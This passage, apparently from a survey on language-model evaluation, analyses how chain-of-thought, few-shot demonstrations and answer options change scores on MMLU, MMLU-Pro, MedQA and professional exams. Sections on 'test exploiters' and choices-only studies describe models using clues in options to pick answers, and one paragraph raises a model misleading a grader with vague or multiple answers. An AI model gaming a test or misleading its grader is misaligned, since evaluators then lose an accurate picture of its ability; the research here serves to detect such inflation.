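| ChatGPT | 54.4 → 50.0 (−4.4) | 41.4 → 35.0 (−6.4) |
| Claude-v1.3 | 54.2 → 54.2 (0.0) | 39.0 → 39.2 (+0.2) |
| Claude-instant-v1.0 | 45.9 → 44.5 (−1.4) | 35.5 → 33.4 (−2.1) |
| GLM-130B | 40.3 → 28.8 (−11.5) | 30.3 → 22.6 (−7.7) |
| LLaMA-65B | 38.8 → 30.3 (−8.5) | 31.7 → 21.4 (−10.3) |
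| ChatGLM-6B | 34.5 → 34.5 (0.0) | 23.1 → 26.1 (+3.0) |
| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 33.3 → 25.4 (−7.9) | 27.3 → 15.4 (−11.9) |
| MOSS | 31.1 → 31.2 (+0.1) | 24.0 → 21.6 (−2.4) |

Reasoning raised no model's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. It helped GPT-4 much more in some subjects, raising its accuracy from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics. If all eight hard subjects count equally, these two gains add up to more than the total gain across the subset, so GPT-4's accuracy must have fallen slightly on average in the other six.

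Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results. Many C-Eval subjects need little reasoning, so the extra steps may lower accuracy, and some models can't use a chain of thought well because they weren't trained on any. They cite an earlier finding that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the MMLU accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model by eight points.

GPT-4 scored slightly lower overall with chain-of-thought but higher on the hard subset, which fits the explanation that the other questions don't need reasoning. That explanation doesn't fit LLaMA-65B, which lost even more on the subjects that need calculation. Poor training for reasoning explains its loss better, because it is a base model. Some of the loss was probably in v, since three of the models fell from above chance to below 25% on the hard subset. Huang and colleagues left out Bloomz-mt and Chinese-Alpaca-13B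 because they failed to produce valid reasoning for many questions. ChatGPT's loss of 6.4 points is harder to explain, because it was a tuned model and reasoning ought to help on those subjects.

### Which questions benefit

Later models make better use of written reasoning, but the benefit depends heavily on the kind of question. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

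They then ran their own zero-shot tests of 14 instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets. They adapted the extraction rule to each model and dataset so that no more than about 15% of replies were unreadable in any test. They also measured where in the reply the answer began, to check that models told to answer at once did so. The table gives their averages over all 14 models.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
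|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Reading and informal reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Professional exams can fall anywhere in this table. On the logical reasoning questions of the US law school admission test, which ask about arguments in ordinary language, seven models improved with a chain of thought and seven got worse, for an average loss of 0.7 points. On the same test's logic puzzles, the models gained about two points on average, but none got more than 38.3% right. Those puzzles require step-by-step deduction, which the models of 2024 apparently often couldn't carry out even in writing.

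MMLU mixes recall with calculation. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. About a tenth did, and the paper attributes as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning to that tenth. That figure is near the top of the range across models, from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%.

GPT-4o is a more typical case. It gained 4.2 points on MMLU, 2.4 from questions with an equals sign and 1.8 from the rest. Questions with an equals sign are a much smaller group, so accuracy on them rose by about 23 points, compared with 2 points on the others.

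An equals sign is a rough test for arithmetic, because a reply can state a calculation in words, such as "40% of £30,000 is £12,000". Part of the 2-point gain may therefore also come from arithmetic. The test also depends on the model's reply, so an examiner can't use it to identify calculation questions in advance. Subject names aren't a reliable guide either. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the business section of MMLU-Pro from 44.0% to 67.8%, and Sprague and colleagues found that many of these questions involve calculations about wealth.

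They separated planning from execution on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to find out which part of the reasoning helps. The model first wrote a short program as its plan, then answered at once, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to a computer to run. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on a version with larger numbers.

| Method | Ordinary numbers | Larger numbers |
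|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6 | 5.5 |
| Plan, then written working | 78.7 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 86.4 | 32.4 |
| Plan, then run by computer | 80.3 | 57.9 |

Showing the model a correct method barely helped when it still had to produce the result immediately. This supports the explanation based on limited computation, and suggests that a model can score low on an answer-only tax exam even if it has learned the tax rules.

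### Why reasoning helps more on MMLU-Pro

Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a much larger difference on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) reports that it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.5 on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.3 points on MMLU-Pro and lost 0.2 on MMLU. GPT-4o's small gain on MMLU doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that chain-of-thought is harmful on that test.

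Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, and added problems from science websites, college exams and a collection of questions that require theorems. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, so that most questions have ten options in total.

The additional options can explain only a little of the difference. Suppose every reply is readable, the chosen letter always matches the answer the model reached, and guesses are random. Raising k, the share of questions answered without guessing, by 10 points then raises the score by 7.5 points with four options and by 9 with ten. At that ratio, a gain of 1.5 points with four options would become 1.8 with ten, far less than the observed 19.1.

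The questions themselves must be the main reason chain-of-thought helps more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, about 44% of MMLU-Pro questions had an equals sign in the question or in GPT-4o's reply, compared with 10% for MMLU. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score by about 39 points on those MMLU-Pro questions and by only one point on the rest.

Models that write out their reasoning still make errors because they lack knowledge. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's remaining errors on MMLU-Pro and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to calculation.

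### Demonstrations with and without reasoning

The effects of demonstrations and reasoning are easier to compare when the same models are given the same test with and without each. Sprague and colleagues repeated part of their study with few-shot prompts and found that demonstrations hardly changed which datasets benefit from reasoning. This table averages the scores from their appendix over the ten models tested in all four combinations on each dataset, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

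| Test | Answer-only: zero-shot → few-shot | Chain-of-thought: zero-shot → few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5) | 68.6 → 70.8 | 71.9 → 73.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (5) | 39.8 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 50.0 |
| Law school test, logical reasoning (3) | 62.1 → 63.1 | 60.7 → 61.8 |
| GSM8K, free response (8) | 25.4 → 26.4 | 80.7 → 81.3 |

Demonstrations add between about half a point and two points in every cell. The effect of reasoning without demonstrations ranges from a loss of 1.4 points on the law questions to a gain of 55 on school mathematics. Answer-only demonstrations are therefore a very poor substitute for reasoning when a question needs calculation, although they did better than reasoning on the law questions.

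Five-shot prompts raised the scores of all ten models on answer-only MMLU, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained the most, and only 0.2% of its replies were unreadable with either zero-shot or five-shot prompts, so the demonstrations must have changed which options it chose. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 7.3 points for Qwen 2 72B, whose share of unreadable replies fell from 12.2% to 2.6%. If unreadable replies were scored as wrong, about two-thirds of this gain came from the increase in readable replies, and accuracy on readable replies rose by only about 2.5 points.

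A chain of thought uses far more computation than a single-letter answer. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining the answers from several direct prompts. On questions where reasoning raises accuracy by only a point, equal computation could remove its advantage.

### GPT-4 and Medprompt

For medical questions, the best-known attempt to separate these effects comes from Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*. They developed a method called Medprompt and tested GPT-4 on the 1,273 US questions in MedQA. It works like this:

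1. For each test question, find the five solved training questions closest to it in meaning.
2. Add reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for those questions earlier, leaving out any question for which its reasoning ended in a wrong answer.
3. Let the model reason and answer five times, with the options in a different order each time.
4. Take the most frequent answer.

Medprompt scored 90.2%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary five-shot prompt. Nori and colleagues introduced its techniques one at a time and measured each improvement. Reasoning added 3.4 points, demonstrations added 2.2, and shuffling with voting added another 2.2.

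Nori and colleagues warn that their figures for Medprompt depend on the order in which they added the techniques. The MMLU averages from Sprague and colleagues show a similar effect. Demonstrations add 2.2 points to an answer-only prompt but 1.4 to a prompt with reasoning, and reasoning adds 3.3 points without demonstrations but 2.5 with them. Averaging over both orders gives 1.8 points for demonstrations and 2.9 for reasoning, which add up to the full gain of 4.7. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Calculating it for Medprompt would require testing all eight combinations of its three techniques, which Nori and colleagues left to future work.

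The source of the reasoning matters too. With the same number of fixed demonstrations and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinical experts and 86.9% with reasoning it wrote itself. GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed than the experts'. The expert-written reasoning improved on the ordinary five-shot prompt by only 2.4 points, about as much as GPT-4 gained from answer-only demonstrations on the same questions.

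Nori and colleagues also applied Medprompt to eight tests outside their medical collection, including professional accounting, law and nursing. It raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points over the zero-shot prompt. That gain comes from all of Medprompt's techniques together, so it doesn't show how much demonstrations alone help on accounting or law exams.

### The same questions with a reasoning model

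OpenAI trained o1-preview, which it released in September 2024, to reason before it replies. In their follow-up to Medprompt, Nori and colleagues found that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with no demonstrations and no special technique. GPT-4o scored 84.4% with a zero-shot prompt.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of o1-preview's advantage. Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024 took place after the model's training data ended, and on 275 questions from it, o1-preview scored 98.2% zero-shot, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, however, o1-preview scored 93.6%, two points below GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

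Nori and colleagues found that adding five demonstrations to the prompt made o1-preview worse on MedQA, a drop they describe as significant. They ran each prompt three times because the model's replies vary between runs. Across their other medical tests, demonstrations had inconsistent effects and lowered performance on average. Voting over several runs still helped on every test, and a more detailed task description helped slightly.

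They suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, and point out that OpenAI's guide warns against adding too much retrieved material. o1-preview also had very little room to improve, which could explain why demonstrations didn't help, but not why they made its results worse. At 96% accuracy, it got only about 51 MedQA questions wrong, and some of those have errors in the answer key or lack necessary information.

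### Demonstrations for models that write out their reasoning

Demonstrations have also lost much of their value for ordinary instruction-tuned models that write out their reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, among others. It used only free-response mathematics problems, so its results apply to exams indirectly at best.

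Every prompt Cheng and colleagues used told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Widely used test programs scored the last number in the reply instead of the boxed one, which marked many correct zero-shot answers as wrong. Demonstrations appeared to help under that rule, but when Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number, most of the stronger models did as well or better without them. This result changed little across seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations.

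The demonstrations had raised v in the formula under a poor extraction rule. Some weaker or older models, namely Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, still solved clearly more problems with demonstrations under the corrected rule, perhaps because the examples showed kinds of reasoning that these models couldn't produce on their own.

Cheng and colleagues considered whether the examples were too easy for strong models. They replaced them with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and by Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model in the Qwen family. These usually worked better than the traditional examples, but rarely better than no examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" did little harm in most settings. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the content of the examples and follow the instruction.

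That conclusion may not extend to reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* found that these models lost accuracy partly because they copied unsuitable steps from worked solutions, so they were not ignoring the solutions. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that worked solutions in the prompt are at best unnecessary for a capable model and sometimes distracting.

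None of this shows how answer-only demonstrations affect a model that answers without reasoning. GPT-5.2 gained about one point from four demonstrations when it classified texts without reasoning, but those tasks weren't exams.

### Measuring a current model without its reasoning

A reasoning model told to return only the answer can still reason before it replies. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview two prompts that asked for only the answer. One described an emergency and asked for the quickest possible reply, while the other told the model to take as much time as it needed. Under both prompts, the model could reason in hidden tokens before giving a visible reply that might be a single letter. Its accuracy tended to be higher when it used more hidden tokens.

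An answer-only test of a 2026 model therefore has to control the hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply. If the developer allows it, the examiner can switch reasoning off and limit the reply to a few tokens. Where the interface reports reasoning tokens, as OpenAI's did for o1-preview, the examiner can check that there were none. For models whose whole reply is visible, the examiner can instead check how early the answer appears. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, direct answers typically began within the first 60 characters, while answers after a chain of thought usually began several hundred characters in.

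Another method is to start the reply for the model, with text such as "Answer: (", so that a letter should come next. Sprague and colleagues couldn't do this with the closed models in their study, which didn't accept a partly written reply. In that case, demonstrations are one of the few remaining ways to show the model that a bare letter should come first. A few-shot prompt is therefore a sensible way to measure answer-only ability, but the score also includes any other effects of the demonstrations.

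Requiring a short answer may understate what a model can do even without reasoning. A reply that begins with an explanation may get no credit, as happened to Gemini 3 Pro on MMLU. Forcing the first token to be a letter prevents this, but the most probable letter may be a poor guide to what a model has learned if it was trained to reason first, because that training does little to make it work out the answer by the first token.

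Practice with multiple-choice questions greatly improved the MMLU scores of some older base models. If practice in answering immediately had a similar effect on a reasoning model, part of its low answer-only score would come from unfamiliarity with the task. On the dosage question, practice might help the model do the four steps without writing them out, but it would still have to do them in a single pass through its layers.

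## Comparison with free-response questions

Zero-shot and five-shot prompts both include the right answer among the lettered options. A free-response test omits these options, and several recent studies report that scores then fall by 20 points or more.

### What the options add

Here is an invented question about an investment:

```
A firm pays £10,000 for a machine. The machine brings in £6,000
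after one year and £7,200 after two. What is the internal rate
of return?
A. 16%
B. 20%
C. 32%
D. No two-year investment ever has a rate of return
Answer:
```

The internal rate of return is the yearly discount rate at which the receipts are worth exactly what the firm paid. To produce it, a model has to solve a quadratic equation for r:

10,000 = 6,000/(1 + r) + 7,200/(1 + r)²

A model that can't do this can still choose B, because the options help in several ways:

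- It can check an option by putting it into the equation. At 20%, the receipts are worth £5,000 + £5,000, exactly the price. At 16%, they are worth about £10,523.
- It can eliminate C, since 32% is the profit over both years together and the yearly rate must be lower.
- It can use the wording of D. Sweeping statements are seldom right in exams, so D looks wrong even to somebody who knows no finance.

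When elimination or clues in the wording leave only two of the four options, g, the accuracy of guesses, rises from 25% to 50%. Checking the options raises k, because the model identifies the right one even though it couldn't have produced the answer itself. An answer-only prompt makes such checking hard, but it does much less to stop a model from noticing an odd phrase.

### Showing the options before or after the reasoning

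Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and sets of mathematics and economics problems, and varied what the models could see:

| Condition | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Options before reasoning | The question and options together |
| Options after reasoning | The question first, then the options once it has reasoned |
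| No options | The question only, so it must state the answer |
| Options only | The options without the question |
| "No other option is correct" | This phrase in place of one option, which in a quarter of four-option questions is the right one |

To allow for lucky guesses, they compared the score with options to what the free-response score would predict. With n options, the excess is

E = A(options) − [A(free) + (1 − A(free))/n]

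The part in square brackets is the predicted score of a model that chooses correctly whenever it could have produced the answer and guesses at random on the rest. If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, the predicted score is 70% and the excess is 20 points.

Before correcting for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none. Nearly every model still did better with options after the correction. OpenAI's o3 must have had a smaller gap, because it scored 77.34% without options. Even a perfect score with options would be only 23 points higher, or 17 after correcting for guessing among four options.

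Part of the gap comes from near misses, in which a model works out a slightly wrong figure and then picks the closest option. Near misses explained about 23% of the cases in which reasoning models were right with options and wrong without them, and 86% of such cases for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model without reasoning training. Raman and colleagues also marked free responses with a program that compares numbers and formulas, so the gap mostly describes questions whose answers are short numbers or formulas, and the program may have marked some correct answers wrong because of unusual notation.

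Multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of free-response ability when models reasoned before seeing the options. This finding applies best to models without reasoning training, which could then pick a letter in a single token. Reasoning models reasoned again after seeing the options, which let them use the clues in those options.

Options can also lower a model's score. Some models solved a question in free response and then chose the wrong letter, at rates from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Raman and colleagues gave credit for a right answer in either form when they estimated how much models gained from reading the options alongside the question, so these errors don't explain the gain.

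The option "No other option is correct" makes elimination riskier because the correct answer may not be among the other options. Most reasoning models lost 2 to 15 points when they reasoned first and then chose from a list that included this option. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it only 58% of the time when it was correct. The model rarely chose it when another option was correct, so it wasn't simply biased toward this option.

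The summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. In the Alder question, B matches the error of subtracting the residual value too early, but a model that answers B may have made a different mistake.

### Choosing without the question

Clues in the options can raise a model's score even when it isn't shown the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* gave four open models only the answer options from MMLU, HellaSwag and the science test ARC. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote the right endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference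 in style may reveal many of the answers.

The paper tested three explanations:

- **Memorised answers.** The models saw the question with four blank options, or with the right answer printed four times. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well, and the scores beat the baseline just once, by very little.
- **Clues in single options.** The models judged each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU they did worse than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped.
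- **Guessing the question.** The models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. In 43 cases where LLaMA-2 reached the right option through a question that the options could answer, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the test with 12 newer models and zero-shot prompts in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025, revised 2026). They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. Without seeing the questions, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

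Written reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Models can therefore often use clues in the options even on an answer-only test. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without written reasoning, so their answer-only scores on that exam may depend little on the questions. When they could reason, having the question made a clear difference.

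Raman and colleagues found a larger effect of reasoning. In their options-only condition, reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher on average than other models, and 5.3 points higher when "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options. Part of the 12.6 points may reflect other strengths of the reasoning models, because Raman and colleagues compared different models, whereas Balepur and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning.

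A model can score well without seeing the question by reasoning about the options rather than using shallow cues. Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought from three models on ARC. In some, the model used a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options, looked for a shared property or tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question, it matched the original 83% of the time if the model chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

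A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options, so not every such success shows a flaw in the test. The evidence for this is limited, because a chain of thought may not show how the model chose its answer, and some test questions may have been in the training data. Inferring a missing question also takes skill, but a different skill from answering the question without options.

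Rewriting an option can remove a clue to the answer. One ARC question asks which of four options would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but its reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

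Adding more wrong options may not stop a model from finding the right answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It got 39% on MMLU, which has four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.19 and 0.34, so the options revealed more about the answer in MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and a trained model may learn to recognise their style.

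Raman and colleagues, by contrast, found that most models without such training made less use of the options in MMLU-Pro than of those in MMLU. Chandak and colleagues' own model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro before training, or 0.14 corrected for chance. The options evidently contain the clues, but a model needs examples to make full use of them.

### Matching free responses to a known answer

Free-response tests avoid these clues, but somebody has to mark the replies. The method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, answer matching, works like this:

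1. Give the model the question without its options.
2. Let it write a free response.
3. Give a second model the question, the response and the right answer, and ask whether the response means the same as the right answer.

A judge model that isn't given the right answer has to solve the question, or at least check a solution. It is more likely to accept a wrong reply than a judge that only has to compare the reply with the right answer.

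Chandak and colleagues compared several methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check a free response exactly. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
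| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the right answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements under multiple choice, the model got the question right with options and wrong without them. These results suggest that a right choice is weak evidence that the same model could have produced the answer, not that multiple choice is marked badly.

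Answers in ordinary language are harder to match than numbers, so the researchers also marked 800 replies by hand on each of two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The larger recent models they tried using to match answers agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did. Older models were much less reliable, so the method became practical only recently.

Models also ranked differently on free-response questions. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models, including a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, moved down. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies had tuned the first three for conversation, where users don't supply options. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points, and the best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, got about 60%.

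### Professional fields

#### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, wrote a medical exam about a fictional organ, the Glianorex, so that nobody could have studied for it. A physician invented the organ and described its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this description into textbooks, wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks, and translated the questions into French.

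Without access to the textbooks, the models averaged 63.8% under a zero-shot answer-only prompt with letter-probability scoring. Two physicians each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions, about what random guessing would give. DeepSeek V3, tested separately, scored 70.1% with the questions and 46.5% with the options alone. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score with the questions by only 0.2 points.

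The model sometimes reasoned from ordinary medical principles, for example by treating an invented disease like real autoimmune diseases. At other times it tended to choose options that were unusually specific or sounded like correct exam answers. Option length did not explain its choices.

The exam shows how far g, the accuracy of guessing, can rise above chance. If a model could guess with 64% accuracy, an overall accuracy of 80% would mean that it identified only about 45% of the right options without guessing. With blind guessing, that share would be 73%.

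But 64% is probably too high an estimate for exams written by people, because language models wrote these questions and other language models may easily recognise patterns in their writing. GPT-4 Turbo also answered questions from an exam that it had partly written. Griot and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using two question writers, but both were language models.

#### Restructured Polish exams

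Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, worked with real questions for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They altered 26,077 of 38,431 questions in one of four ways:

- If the options were combinations of numbered statements, the model had to list every true statement.
- If an option said something like "answers C and D are correct", they removed it and asked for all the right answers.
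- In some questions, "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right option.
- If a question made sense by itself, they removed the options.

The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones. These losses reflect stricter scoring as well as less help from the options. In the first two formats, a model that finds three of four true statements gets no credit, so the task is harder even for a model that never used clues in the options.

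The free-response answers were also difficult to mark. A language model used as a grader agreed with medical experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.649, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts accepted 220 of 743 replies (30%), while the grading model accepted 270 (36%). The grading model often missed invented medical terms and errors in unnecessary detail. Some replies also answered a reasonable reading of the question that the original options would have ruled out.

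#### Electric power

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tested models on questions from 35 areas of the power industry. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to EPRI Journal. EPRI (2026) describes three phases: multiple choice from memory, multiple choice with web search, and open-ended questions. Leading models scored 83–86% on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, accuracy was about 27 points lower, and EPRI reports 46–71% for top models on expert-level items.

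Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give early results for four models. All of them could search the web in both tests, and harder questions counted for more.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 88 | 52 |

The four models scored equally well when given answer options, but their scores differed by up to 15 points without them. A utility choosing among the models by their multiple-choice scores would have missed that difference.

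The American Public Power Association describes the 27-point drop as measured on the same questions, but EPRI rewrote only a subset as open-ended. If the multiple-choice average covers the full set and the subset was harder, part of the drop comes from the choice of questions. The scores in the table come from models with web search, so they don't measure how well those four models answer without it.

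### Why examiners keep the options

Multiple-choice marking takes little work and is exact once the program has read the chosen letter. Free-response marking adds a second source of error, as the Polish exams show, but it works better when the questions are chosen to suit it. Liu and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models to mark answers to rewritten exam questions, and the marks agreed with those of human markers on 95.33% of a sample of 200 replies. The remaining disagreement, on about one reply in twenty, matters when two prompts differ by only a point or two.

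A model might also mislead the marker, for instance by giving a vague reply or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when a language model marks its answers. They also found that free-response evaluation, including the marking, often cost no more than multiple-choice evaluation, because models write longer replies when given options.

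Another reason to keep the answer options is that they allow comparison with people. A licensing board sets its pass mark for candidates who see the options, so a free-response score has no human standard. The comparison is still imperfect, because options may help a model more than a person, as they did on the Glianorex exam. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) argues for improving multiple-choice tests with methods from educational testing instead of abandoning them.

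Many questions also change or lose their meaning without options. For example, "Which of the following is a current asset?" has many right answers once the options are removed. Raman and colleagues removed unfinished sentences and questions with phrases such as "which of the following" from MMLU-Pro, which left 7,130 of its 12,032 questions. Chandak and colleagues had people check that each question was specific and had a single answer, which removed more than half of the questions. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics, so a free-response version of an exam may cover its subjects in quite different proportions.

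Rewriting allows more questions to be used without options, but it can also change them. Human raters checked Liu and colleagues' rewritten questions and judged the intended answer unchanged in 91.67% of their ratings. A fair comparison therefore has to use the questions that remain, both with and without options, and someone has to check that the two versions of each question have the same answer.

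### Why the five-shot gain can't reveal this inflation

Zero-shot and five-shot prompts both include the answer options. If clues in the options add ten points to each score, those points cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. A five-shot gain of zero is therefore no evidence that either score reflects what the model could answer without the options.

The clues can also make the gain smaller. Suppose that demonstrations raise the share of right options a model can identify from 50% to 60%, with every reply readable and every letter correct:

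| Accuracy of guesses | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Five-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, blind guessing | 62.5 | 70.0 | +7.5 |
| 50%, with clues | 75.0 | 80.0 | +5.0 |

The clues add 12.5 points to the zero-shot score and 10 to the five-shot score, but an examiner can't detect this effect from the two scores in the second row alone. Better guesses alone could also explain the rise from 75% to 80%, for instance if the demonstrations show that the right option is usually the most specific one.

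An evaluator could separate these cases by running the zero-shot and few-shot prompts again without the questions, then without the options, and changing the demonstrations to match. If five demonstrations help as much without the questions as with them, they are probably helping the model use clues in the options. If they also help in free response, the gain can't depend on the options alone. Existing choices-only studies don't make this comparison, since *Artifacts or Abduction* used only few-shot prompts and Balepur and colleagues used zero-shot prompts on different models.

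Five solved questions in the prompt could also raise free-response scores without the model knowing any more medicine. They show how specific an answer should be, for example whether to name a drug or only its class, so some replies could earn marks they would otherwise lose for missing detail.

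## Which prompts published scores use, and the reasons given

Developers usually choose a prompt to suit the model's stage of training. They give base models demonstrations, most often five. They give finished models (those that have been through instruction tuning and any later training) an instruction and let them reason before answering. None of the reports described below publishes both zero-shot and five-shot answer-only scores for the same model on the same exam, so readers can't use them to calculate how much five demonstrations improve a score.

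### Base models and finished models

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes how it prompted both the base model and the finished model. It gave the base model five answer-only demonstrations on MMLU and C-Eval, where the model scored 85.8% and 89.6%, and five demonstrations with reasoning on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 62.3%. The finished model scored 84.4% on MMLU-Pro with a template consisting of a single instruction to answer the question and put the letter in a marked place. Both the training and the prompt had changed, so the 22-point rise doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

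Yandex covers only a base model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). It uses five demonstrations by default, and those for MMLU-Pro include reasoning. It uses none for the hardest mathematics and programming problems, because demonstrations can limit how long the model reasons.

Other developers make much the same division. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, used five demonstrations for its base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). OpenAI's test collection *simple-evals* uses zero-shot chain-of-thought for chat and reasoning models, as does *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of training models to reason.

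| Source | Stage | Exam | Demonstrations | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | Base | MMLU | 5 | No |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Base | MMLU, C-Eval | 5 | No |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Base | MMLU-Pro | 5 | Yes |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Finished | MMLU-Pro | 0 | Yes |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Base | MMLU-Pro | 5 | Yes |
| *Native Reasoning Models* | Finished | MMLU | 0 | Yes |
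| *simple-evals* | Finished | MMLU | 0 | Yes |

The switch to zero-shot prompts for finished models is recent. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that Ai2 still used both zero-shot and few-shot prompts when it trained its instruction-tuned model Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024. He says that by early 2025 everyone was using zero-shot prompts for such models.

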